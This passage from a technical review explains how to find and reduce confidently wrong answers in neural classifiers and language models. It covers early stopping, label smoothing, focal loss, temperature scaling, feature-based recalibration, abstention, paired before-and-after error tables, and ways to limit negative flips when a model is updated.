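Stopping at the lowest ECE selects pass 2 and loses five points of accuracy. Stopping at the lowest loss selects pass 6. Berta and colleagues' rule is to fit a temperature after each pass, keep the version with the lowest corrected loss, and apply its correction permanently. This selects pass 20, and lowering its confidence to 0.83 removes all 17 confident errors. Without the correction, pass 20 would be the worst choice of the three, so the rule suits only a team that will correct the confidence and has held-out labels for fitting the temperature.

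Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and tried stopping when expected calibration error on the validation set was lowest. This improved calibration on the test images but significantly raised the test error. Berta and colleagues report that their own stopping rule gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping across several kinds of model and data.

Stopping early can also prevent some of the corrections the team wanted, because a network learns the label of an isolated example late, as in Ren's experiments. A few benign moles photographed with rulers, among hundreds of malignant ones, may be isolated examples. If training stops before the network has learned them, it may keep treating the ruler as a sign of cancer. The delay is useful when a label is wrong, because the network has less time to memorise it. Before choosing a stopping point, the team should therefore check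 whether the model has learned the labelled examples they most wanted it to get right.

The choice is also noisy when the held-out set is small. With 100 examples, one error made with 0.98 confidence adds about 0.04 to the average loss, more than the gap between some of the figures in the table. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that its ranking measure could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the results vary this much, a team should look for a trend over several epochs instead of picking the best one.

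### Losses that limit confidence

Instead of stopping early, a team can change the loss to penalize extreme confidence. Label smoothing replaces the correct class's target of 1 with a slightly lower number. In Mukhoti and colleagues' version, the correct class gets 0.95 and the other classes share the remaining 0.05. With two classes, the loss is then lowest when the margin between the logits is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and widening the margin further increases the loss.

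Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

where γ, often 3, controls how quickly the weight falls. For the photograph of a dog that the model called a cat with confidence 0.94, focal loss with γ = 3 makes the gradient about a quarter larger than cross-entropy does. For an equally confident right answer it cuts the gradient to about a thousandth. The loss therefore concentrates training on labelled errors and greatly slows the growth of confidence once the model has corrected them.

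Mukhoti and colleagues compared these losses on images and text. Each cell gives ECE in percentage points, followed by the share of wrong answers.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 17.5 / 23.3% | 7.8 / 23.4% | 5.1 / 22.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 15.3 / 49.8% | 15.2 / 47.1% | 1.9 / 49.7% |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 17.9 / 26.7% | 4.8 / 26.0% | 8.7 / 29.3% |
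| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 7.4 / 12.9% | 4.8 / 13.2% | 16.1 / 12.2% |

Both losses usually improved calibration, but each failed on some data. Focal loss more than doubled ECE on the film-review sentences, where it made the model so underconfident that the best correction was to double the logits. Label smoothing hardly changed ECE on Tiny-ImageNet. In Xie and colleagues' later tests, label smoothing lowered ECE on Tiny-ImageNet from 5.5 to 3.8 points but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. In the same tests, focal loss cut ECE on Tiny-ImageNet to 1.6 points but lowered accuracy by one and a half points.

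Label smoothing and focal loss predictably make a model underconfident on inputs with more than one defensible answer. Suppose 90% of annotators choose class A, the rest choose B, and the training data preserve this mixture. The best probability for A is then 0.9 under cross-entropy, 0.86 under label smoothing and only about 0.65 under focal loss with γ = 3. A user who acts only on answers above 0.8 would ignore A under focal loss, even though A is right nine times out of ten. Both methods can reduce the number of confident errors partly by lowering confidence in good answers, so a team should also count the right answers above its threshold.

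In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that label smoothing can preserve calibration during supervised fine-tuning of language models. It helped much less in some settings, which they attribute to the size of the model's hidden layers and vocabulary. Standard implementations of smoothing also use a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, so they wrote a program that computes the loss using less memory.

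Xie and colleagues' method sets a different target for each input, whereas label smoothing uses the same target for easy and difficult inputs. It saves a copy of the model from the early point where validation ECE is lowest, then trains again with added penalties for moving away from that copy's probabilities and from the class structure in its features. They report better calibration than existing methods across eight models. The method requires extra training to obtain the early copy. It can also hinder a team trying to repair a deployed model, because if the early copy still classifies the dog as a cat with high confidence, the penalty pulls the model back towards the error that the label should correct.

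Wang and colleagues' selective penalty avoids this problem because it applies only to examples that already have a low loss, leaving the full cross-entropy gradient on the labelled errors. When they applied the penalty to all examples, accuracy fell. A team with a deployed classifier could adapt the idea by smoothing the labels of inputs the model already gets right and keeping ordinary labels for its errors. However, Wang and colleagues measured ECE, not the number of confident errors.

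## When to correct the confidence instead of the answers

A team can also leave the network's weights alone and fit a separate correction to its confidence. This doesn't change any answers, but when u = 4, lowering the confidence of a confident error brings four-fifths of the benefit of correcting the answer. It was also the realistic goal for several groups of errors in the invented review of skin photographs, such as those where the photograph lacked the needed detail.

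Finding out where a model fails can take fewer labels than teaching it the right answers. Suppose a network answers "trout" with confidence 0.95 for every photograph in a group of similar ones. The team labels ten of them and finds three trout and seven fish of five other species. If the network were right about 80% of the group, a sample of ten would contain three or fewer trout less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten labels are therefore enough to conclude that nobody should act on these answers if acting requires at least an 80% chance of being right. But ten labels are far too few to teach the network to distinguish the six species, because most of the species have only one or two examples.

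### One temperature for every input

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. The team picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and so lowers the confidence. For the dog photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1, T = 2 reduces the confidence in "cat" from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so no answer changes. Because T is the only number to fit, about a hundred labels can be enough.

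But a photograph of a real cat with logits 5, 2 and 1 also drops to 0.74. Temperature scaling cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one with the same logits. It helps even less with two classes, because it keeps all inputs in the same order of confidence, so the user could get the same decisions by moving the threshold.

When Li and colleagues moved their CIFAR-10 network to STL-10, temperature scaling left all its confidences close to 0.5. Resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from an already low 0.014 to zero. Their own method, which also uses the network's features, raised resolution to 0.154.

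The paper's results for temperature scaling deserve some suspicion, though. With an accuracy of 47%, confidences near 0.5 should give a Brier score of about 0.25, but the reported score is 0.387. On ImageCLEF, temperature scaling worsened the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.556, which is worse than the 0.268 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 1. Since T = 1 would have left the confidences unchanged, the fitting procedure probably failed on that task.

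Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, gave temperature scaling a more favourable test, with 30,000 labelled images from the new conditions. They compared it with a small network that takes all the logits as input and has an extra output class for "the classifier is wrong". Each cell gives the ECE in percentage points, followed by the Brier score.

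| Classifier and new data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Extra "wrong" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, images rotated, shifted and zoomed | 31.8 / 0.300 | 2.5 / 0.174 | 1.6 / 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, images rotated, shifted and zoomed | 28.2 / 0.280 | 9.2 / 0.174 | 2.3 / 0.137 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% of images from another collection | 24.3 / 0.225 | 14.4 / 0.140 | 2.0 / 0.087 |

A single temperature provided most of the correction to the classifier's confidence on the altered CIFAR-100 images, but it left a large error when the data mixed familiar images with foreign ones. The mixed data needed two different corrections because the classifier was nearly always right about the familiar images and nearly always wrong about the foreign ones. This test is also easier than most real shifts, because the familiar images came from the classifier's training set and most of the foreign ones belonged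 to none of its classes.

Li and colleagues also expect temperature scaling to do as well as their method when a shift affects all inputs alike, such as when part of every image is missing. In their results on cropped CIFAR-100, which comes close to that case, their method still did better.

The network with the extra class needs many labels if trained from scratch. Shao and colleagues therefore trained one on mildly altered images and refitted only its last few parameters for each new dataset, using 320 labels and another 200 for choosing settings. On the mixed images, this gave an ECE of 3.1 points. However, it was worse at ranking than temperature scaling, giving a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one in 89% of cases, compared with 93% for temperature scaling.

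### Learning from labelled neighbours

The method of Li and colleagues relies on a regularity they observed in the network's last hidden layer. An answer is more likely to be wrong if the network also gave wrong answers to inputs with similar features. They model this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function from a few measured points and gives an uncertainty for every estimate. It works as follows:

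1. Run all the operational inputs through the network, labelled or not, and group their representations into clusters, usually a few dozen.
2. Label the input at the centre of each cluster.
3. For each labelled input, compute h, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the network's confidence. A wrong answer given at 0.95 has h = −0.95.
4. Estimate h for every other input from the labelled inputs in its cluster, and add the estimate to the network's confidence.
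5. Label the input whose label is most likely to change a decision, update the estimates in its cluster, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

The fourth step needs a measure of similarity. For two inputs whose representations are a distance d apart, it is

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The estimated correction for a new input, called the posterior mean, is then

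μ = k_new K⁻¹ h

Here k_new lists the new input's similarities to the labelled inputs, K holds the labelled inputs' similarities to one another, and h lists their values from step 3. Multiplying by the inverse of K keeps two nearly identical labelled inputs from counting as two independent pieces of evidence.

Take a cluster with two labelled inputs. The network was wrong about input A with confidence 0.95 and right about input B with confidence 0.90, so their values of h are −0.95 and +0.10. The similarity between A and B is 0.2. Two new inputs both have a confidence of 0.96. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B, and the formula gives A a weight of 0.77 and B a weight of 0.15. Its correction is

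0.77 × (−0.95) + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ −0.72

The second new input has these similarities the other way round, which makes its correction only −0.06.

| New input | Original confidence | After adding the correction | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly like A, a wrong answer | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Mostly like B, a right answer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Unlike both | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last column allows for uncertainty. With only two labels, the estimates for the first two inputs have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the bell curve around each one extends well below 0 and above 1. Li and colleagues cut off those parts and use the mean of the rest. Under the similarity formula as published, an input unlike any labelled one has a standard deviation of 1, and its confidence drops to about 0.54 even though there is no evidence that the model is wrong about it.

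The method therefore starts with low confidence and restores high confidence only near labelled inputs that the network classified correctly. This helps with rare inputs, such as the scans with metal implants, if the network represents them differently from ordinary scans. It doesn't help when a misclassified input has almost the same features as correctly classified examples of the class it was mistaken for, because those examples are its labelled neighbours and the error keeps its high confidence.

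For the fifth step, Li and colleagues take the distance between each input's estimated confidence and the user's threshold, and divide it by the standard deviation of the estimate. They label the input with the lowest result. With a threshold of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an input at 0.75 scores 0.25 and one at 0.30 scores 2.5. The method labels the input at 0.75, because the one at 0.30 will almost certainly stay below the threshold whatever its label.

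### What a tenth of the labels achieved

Li and colleagues applied the method to all six of their tasks, using only 10% of the available labels. The table shows how many test answers had confidence above 0.9 before and after, averaged over ten runs. The last column adds 1 for each right answer above 0.9 and subtracts 9 for each wrong one, the values that correspond to this threshold.

| Task | Labels used | Errors above 0.9 | Right answers above 0.9 | Net gain |
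|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90 | 74 → 2.5 | 417 → 142 | −249 → +119 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 106 → 12 | 482 → 261 | −472 → +153 |
| STL-10 | 500 | 1,263 → 9.4 | 1,314 → 424 | −10,053 → +339 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 500 | 280 → 9.3 | 772 → 143 | −1,748 → +59 |
| ImageCLEF | 48 | 10 → 2.0 | 46 → 27 | −44 → +9 |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 500 | 137 → 40 | 801 → 554 | −432 → +192 |

In the last three tasks, where fine-tuning on all the labels had not raised accuracy, the method removed 97%, 80% and 71% of the confident errors. The 80% is eight of only ten errors, so the true rate for that task could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

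The method also lowered the confidence of many right answers below the level at which the user would act on them. On cropped CIFAR-100, only 143 of 772 confident right answers stayed above that level. The user no longer loses heavily, but a net gain of 59 on 5,000 images is hardly better than switching the network off. Still, the method lowered confidence more selectively than a uniform cut would, keeping 19% of the confident right answers and only 3% of the confident errors. On down-sampled ImageNet, it kept 69% and 29%. Li and colleagues found that more right answers regained high confidence as they added labels.

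The unusually strong result on STL-10 may be due to the mismatch in class numbers suggested earlier. If the numbers were mismatched, nearly every answer of "automobile", "bird", "frog" or "horse" counted as an error. A method that uses features can learn from a handful of labels to assign low confidence to these four answers specifically, which a single temperature cannot do. The other tasks are therefore a better guide to what the method can do.

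A team may not need a Gaussian process to use this idea. Li and colleagues also tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the same features with all the labels. Its Brier score was 0.162 on cropped CIFAR-100 and 0.167 on down-sampled ImageNet, compared with 0.158 and 0.161 for the Gaussian process and 0.216 and 0.192 for the original confidences. Most of the improvement seems to come from using the features, and a random forest is easier to set up.

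### Letting the model decline to answer

Someone still has to decide what to do with low-confidence answers. A common choice is to abstain, which means giving no answer or passing the input to a person. A language model can also abstain by itself, without labels, if its instructions allow it. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three sets of instructions. Confident errors were wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

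| Instructions | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Confident errors, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| Check your answer first, and abstain if unsure | 57.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 6.4% |
| Abstain if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 74.4% | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The most cautious instructions removed most of the confident errors but also halved the number of right answers. A quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong. With u = 4, a user who acted on all the remaining answers would lose about 12 points per 100 questions, compared with 81 if the model always answered and none if the user never acted on an answer.

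Labels were still needed to find out where abstaining helped. The check-first instructions improved results on medical and social statistics but worsened them on technical standards and literature. Across the 11 subjects, the model's original error rate predicted the benefit well (rank correlation 0.85), but the uncertainty in its stated confidence did not (−0.07). Okutomi also tested whether confident errors are more fragile than confident right answers by adding small disturbances inside three other language models as they processed the same questions. The internal states moved by about the same amount for both groups. The test is indirect because these models had not made the original errors, but its results don't support using instability to find confident errors.

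### Fine-tuning that worked but left confidence unreliable

Confidence may need its own labels even when fine-tuning greatly improves the answers. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks data another AI model has copied from business documents. A small vision-language model marks where each value appears on the page, and a separate network, the calibrator, estimates whether that location is right. They fine-tuned the vision-language model on 10,500 documents and tested it on two unfamiliar kinds of form. Fine-tuning raised the share of fields it located correctly from 2% to 59% on shareholder notices and from 42% to 70% on registrations of foreign agents.

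The confidence did not carry over nearly as well. On documents like those in training, 6% of the locations that the system accepted at a threshold of 0.8 were wrong, compared with 32% on the shareholder notices and about 22% on the registrations.

Harikrishnan and colleagues then continued training the calibrator on a few labelled fields from each new kind of form. Before this extra training, a right location got more confidence than a wrong one in 64% of random pairs on the shareholder notices and 68% on the registrations. After training on 117 and 124 labelled fields respectively, these figures rose to 91% and 83%. Fields on the same form are related, so these labels provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones would, and the 117 fields came from only ten forms.

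A single temperature fitted on 100 fields did less. It lowered ECE by 0.4 to 16 points in all eight tests on the new forms, but 7 to 35 points remained, and it left the ranking unchanged.

A linear model fitted to the old documents could not use the network's internal features to tell right locations from wrong ones on the shareholder notices, scoring 0.49 where chance is 0.5. Refitted on labels from the notices, it scored 0.91. The features still contained the information, but the linear model needed new weights to extract it. A calibrator from the old setting can therefore fail completely even when correctness is easy to read from the network's features in the new setting.

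New labels can also make a calibrator worse. A second output estimated whether the copied value was right. On the registrations, its ranking score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after training on the 124 fields, and was only 0.77 with 358. About 86% of these values were right, so 124 fields would contain only about 17 errors to learn from. A team should keep the old calibrator as a candidate, just as it keeps the old model.

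### Recalibrating or refitting in medicine

Medical statisticians have long faced the same choice with much smaller models. A typical clinical model is a logistic regression that predicts a patient's risk from a few measurements, and a hospital that adopts it can update it to different degrees. The lightest update adds a constant to every logit, which corrects for a higher or lower overall risk. The next also multiplies the logits by a common factor, as temperature scaling does:

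new logit = a + b × old logit

The most extensive update, known as revision, estimates a new coefficient for every measurement. This corresponds to fine-tuning.

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, compared such updates at different sample sizes and preferred the light ones. They recommend revision only when samples are relatively large and it is combined with shrinkage, which pulls the new coefficients back towards their recalibrated values. Van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2013), in *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, reached a similar view for models with more than two outcomes. They found that building a new model from the hospital's own data was unstable, although it might be sensible with larger samples.

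Vergouwe (2017) warns in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* that with a small sample, re-estimating all of a model's coefficients can make its predictions worse than leaving it alone. The paper's procedure uses a series of statistical tests to select the smallest update that full revision does not significantly improve on. For a prostate cancer model, it selected a change to the constant alone, by 2.58, which changes the odds by a factor of about 13. Full revision was also significantly better than the old model in a direct comparison, but it was overfitted. Its logits were too extreme, and the best correction would have been to multiply them by 0.86.

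Light updates are not always enough. In the case study in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the same kind of procedure selected a full refit of the model, which had been developed on a small sample. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* adds that recalibration works poorly when the measurements have different effects in the new setting, because no single constant or factor can correct the predictions for every patient. A network that relies on a shortcut has this problem. If rulers indicate cancer in the training photographs but mean nothing in the clinic, a single temperature will be wrong for the photographs with rulers, for those without them, or for both.

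The medical results only partly carry over to neural networks. A network has millions of weights, which should make refitting riskier, but its features can be good enough that a few labels suffice, as Lee and colleagues showed with five images per class. The medical results support trying the light update first, but we can't use them to predict the sample size at which fine-tuning will start to work better.

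### Switching off parts of a language model

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that falls between changing the confidence and changing the model, because it leaves the weights the same but can change the answers. It switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. To choose them, the method sorts up to 40 labelled multiple-choice questions into four groups, by whether the model is right and whether its confidence is at least 0.5. It then learns which heads sustain the confident errors and which do nothing for the confident right answers, and switches off the eight or ten with the strongest scores.

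On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 4.9 points after this treatment, compared with 5.7 after temperature scaling. The figures for Gemma 2 were 6.0 and 6.6. Many of the gains are about this size, and some are smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement was larger for right answers with low confidence than for the confident errors the method is meant to correct. Ren and colleagues do not report how many confident errors remained.

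A team also can't fix confident errors just by removing the heads linked to them. When Ren and colleagues switched off all of these heads, without their other selection steps, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy about as much. For now, temperature scaling gives most of the benefit of their full method in half a second of computing instead of 70 seconds.

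### Dividing the labels

A team that both fine-tunes and recalibrates should recalibrate last. Fine-tuning changes the logits, so a temperature fitted to the old model no longer suits the new one. It can also move the representations, which changes the distances that a Gaussian process uses.

Recalibration must also use labelled examples that the network did not train on. If the network gets all its training examples right, minimising cross-entropy on them would push T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. A method based on neighbours would also push every confidence towards 1, because it would find no errors near any input.

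The labels therefore have to cover fine-tuning, recalibration and a final test. As on STL-10, any labels left once accuracy has levelled off are better spent on recalibration. To find that point without labelling more data, a team can train on growing portions. With 5,000 labelled skin photographs, it could:

1. Set 1,000 aside for the final test.
2. Set another 1,000 aside for recalibration, and fine-tune separate copies of the model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of the others.
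3. Measure the accuracy of each copy on the recalibration photographs. If the copy trained on 3,000 is no better than the one trained on 2,000, keep the latter and add the spare 1,000 to the recalibration set.
4. Recalibrate the chosen copy, and also the old model, before comparing them. Otherwise fine-tuning may get the credit for an improvement that one temperature would have brought.

The number of labels needed for recalibration depends on the method and the precision required. If 90 of 100 labelled answers with confidence above 0.9 are right, the standard error of that accuracy is 3 percentage points. With 400 such answers and the same accuracy, it is 1.5 points. Fitting a single temperature requires few labels beyond this, while a correction based on features requires labelled errors from each region where the model fails.

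The team with 480 labelled scans has only 384 left after setting its test scans aside, and splitting these between fine-tuning and recalibration could leave too few for either. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate the old model first. Fine-tuning is worth a share of the labels if the error review found a common cause with enough examples, or if the model is so inaccurate that a recalibrated version would hardly ever be confident enough to use. If the team does fine-tune, cross-validation lets it use all 384 scans for both purposes. It fine-tunes five copies, each without a different fifth of the data, and fits one temperature to the copies' answers on the fifths they weren't trained on. It then applies this temperature to a final model trained on all 384 scans. The temperature will be slightly off, because the final model was trained on more data than any of the copies.

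A team that lets a method choose which inputs to label, as in the Gaussian-process procedure, should first draw the test set at random. That procedure tends to pick inputs near the threshold, so accuracy on those inputs is a poor estimate of accuracy in use.

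## Checking the retrained model for old and new errors

After fine-tuning, a team can compare the new model with the old one on the randomly drawn test set. As Li and colleagues' results showed, accuracy is a poor measure of confident errors and can rise even as those errors become more common. Suppose that, on 1,000 test photographs, fine-tuning turns 60 hesitant errors into right answers and 40 hesitant right answers into confident errors. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the user now acts on 40 more wrong answers.

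### A paired table of confident errors

It is better to count the confident errors before and after, but two totals can hide a lot of change. A paired table compares the two models on each photograph. In this invented example, the count falls from 150 to 100:

| | Confident error after | No confident error after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error before | 60 (kept) | 90 (removed) | 150 |
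| No confident error before | 40 (created) | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The totals would be the same if fine-tuning had removed 50 errors and created none. But the 40 new errors matter to people who use the model every day, because they may have learned which of the old model's answers to double-check.

To find out whether the fall could be chance, a team can use a test that goes back to the statistician McNemar in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt it to check whether a faster version of a language model has lost accuracy. Photographs on which both models have the same result don't favour either one, so only the 130 changes count. If neither model were better, each change would be equally likely to be a removal or a creation, like a coin toss. The probability of 40 or fewer creations is then

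Σ_{i=0}^{40} C(130, i) / 2^130

or less than 1 in 100,000. With a tenth of the photographs and the same proportions, the table would show 9 errors removed and 4 created. The probability would be 13%, so the team could not rule out chance.

The test accounts for chance in the choice of photographs but not in the training run, so the team should repeat the fine-tuning with a few random seeds. If the model is a language model, the team should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any retraining. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same question differently on different hardware, even at settings that should remove all randomness.

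The labelled training examples can't replace the test set, because a network that has memorised them would appear to have removed all 150 errors and created none. Examples the team used to fit a temperature or choose between candidates also give too favourable a count.

### What became of each answer

The paired table doesn't distinguish a corrected error from one that only lost confidence. A larger table does. This one continues the invented example, with a threshold of 0.9 and before any recalibration:

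| Before | Confident and right after | Confident error after | Below 0.9 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right (600) | 540 | 25 | 35 |
| Confident error (150) | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Below 0.9 (250) | 90 | 15 | 145 |
| Total | 680 | 100 | 220 |

Of the 90 errors removed, 50 became confident right answers. With the values used earlier for this threshold (1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one), the net result improves from −750 to −220. The user would still be better off ignoring the model, because 100 of the 780 answers above 0.9 are wrong, which is more than one in ten. The team should therefore recalibrate both models and redo the table before choosing between them.

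Other patterns call for other steps:

| What the table shows | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Many errors kept, few similar training examples | Collect more examples of that kind |
| Many errors kept despite plenty of similar examples | Train other layers, or lower the confidence |
| Many errors created | Train in a way that protects the old right answers |
| Too many errors above the threshold for the stated confidence | Recalibrate |
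| About as many errors created as removed | Keep the old model and recalibrate it |

### Right answers that an update breaks

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure in *Positive-Congruent Training* and found that negative flips are common even when the task hasn't changed. They trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, from different random starting weights. Both versions had an error rate of about 30%, but the negative flip rate from the first to the second was 6.4%.

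Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's logits:

loss = cross-entropy + w × ½ ‖z_new − z_old‖²

In the main setting, w is 6 for training images that the old model got right and 1 for the rest. The table lists the new model's error rate, then its negative flip rate.

| Update | Ordinary training | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.3% / 6.4% | 30.5% / 2.4% |
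| Larger network | 25.9% / 4.9% | 26.5% / 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned on twice as many images per class | 24.9% / 3.3% | 24.9% / 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned on twice as many classes | 25.3% / 8.0% | 25.1% / 7.2% |

Fine-tuning on more images most closely matches the situation of a team with new labels. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the error rate from 28.6% to 24.9%, but 3.3% of the answers went from right to wrong, so it must have corrected about 7%. It introduced nearly one error for every two it corrected. Focal distillation introduced fewer errors but also corrected fewer, about 6%.

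Like the penalty in Xie and colleagues' method, this one also encourages the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues tried applying it only to images the old model got right, with a weight of 1, but the negative flip rate in the first experiment fell only to 5.3%. A team could try exempting just the confident errors, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

The negative flip rate also does not account for confidence. Yan and colleagues found that flips tend to occur on images with high uncertainty, though uncertainty does not reliably predict them. Many of the new errors may therefore have confidence below a threshold of 0.9, so a team still has to count the confident ones separately.

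New labels can help too, if they go to the right inputs. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly retrained networks as they added labels. On CIFAR-100, the negative flip rate rose along with accuracy. In an idealised test, they restricted each new batch to images that the previous version had classified correctly but the latest one got wrong. This gave fewer negative flips than labelling images that both versions got wrong, and accuracy was among the highest of the options they tried.

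### Mixing the old and new weights

A team can also reduce negative flips after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, average the two models weight by weight:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

RoBERTa classifiers were fine-tuned on old and new examples together, and each experiment was repeated ten times. Each cell gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate.

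| Data added | Texts | New model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Voice-assistant requests | 83.2% / 2.8% | 83.4% / 1.4% |
| More examples | Banking questions | 86.3% / 1.6% | 85.5% / 0.8% |
| More examples | News articles | 88.3% / 2.4% | 88.0% / 1.5% |
| New classes | Voice-assistant requests | 83.8% / 2.4% | 83.2% / 1.4% |
| New classes | Banking questions | 86.3% / 1.8% | 86.0% / 1.0% |
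| New classes | News articles | 87.9% / 4.2% | 87.6% / 3.6% |

Mixing lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points and roughly halved the negative flips in four of the six cases. For news articles with a new class, the reduction was within the margin of error. The method takes little compute because the team can try many values of α without retraining. The new model must have started from the old one's weights, though, because averaging two models trained separately gave poor accuracy.

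Mixing may be less suitable for confident errors. If fine-tuning changed only the output layer, mixing the old and new weights mixes the logits in the same proportions. Suppose the old model called a benign scan malignant with a logit of 3.9, and fine-tuning moved the logit to −3.9. Mixing with α = 0.5 returns it to 0, which undoes the correction. A less confident error that moved from 0.5 to −3.9 ends at −1.7 and stays corrected. Mixing therefore tends to undo the corrections of the most confident errors first, so the team should choose α by counting confident errors as well as negative flips.

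### Protecting the old classes when adding new ones

Adding a class such as "none of these" is particularly risky because the new class competes with the old ones for the same inputs. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, add a constant to the logits of the new classes during training and remove it afterwards. This forces the network to learn a wider logit margin for the old classes. To limit the harm to the new classes, they also train the network to imitate both the old model and a model trained normally on all the classes.

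An ImageNet experiment doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000. Ordinary training gave a negative flip rate of 9.2% and an overall error rate of 32.9%. One version of the proposed method lowered the flip rate to 6.1% with almost the same overall error, 32.8%. Another lowered the flip rate to 6.0% but raised the overall error to 34.1%.

The first version lowered the error rate on the old classes from 28.4% to 24.7% but barely changed the overall rate. Since the old and new classes are equally numerous, the rate on the new ones must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. That may be a fair exchange for a company whose customers rely on the old classes, but it is a bad one if the team added the new classes because the old model was confidently wrong about those inputs.

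### New facts and forgotten facts in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on facts that are new to it can make it get questions wrong that it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

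The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones. Its accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the questions about well-known facts correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained on facts that it had sometimes got right scored 97.5% after 50 epochs.

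Gekhman and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage. Stopping training early avoided most of it, and so did removing the unknown facts from the training data. The third was to replace the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, this raised accuracy on answered questions from 38.8% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 55.6% of the questions. It therefore answered about 34% of all questions correctly, fewer than with the original answers.

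Later work confirmed the effect but revised the explanation. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models, and accuracy on known facts again fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the random codes lowered it by at most 4. A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. The result fits the earlier formula for a training step, in which a change spreads to inputs that the network represents similarly.

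Their remedy resembles focal distillation. They train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then penalise the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities while it learns the new facts. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. If the team only wants to teach a task or a format, it can train the attention layers alone. In their tests, a model trained this way learned just 1% of the new facts but kept 93% accuracy on the known ones, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA and penalties on changing the weights helped much less than the saved copy.

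A habit of guessing may still explain other errors. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied only the share of known claims in otherwise similar training answers, then asked the model for 500 short biographies. When the model was trained only on known claims, 52% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported by evidence, compared with 39% when it was trained only on unknown claims. But the model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the biographies, while the one trained on unknown claims declined only 4. Many of these people were obscure, so the model trained on unknown claims may have guessed where the other model declined. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, which could be why they found less sign of guessing.

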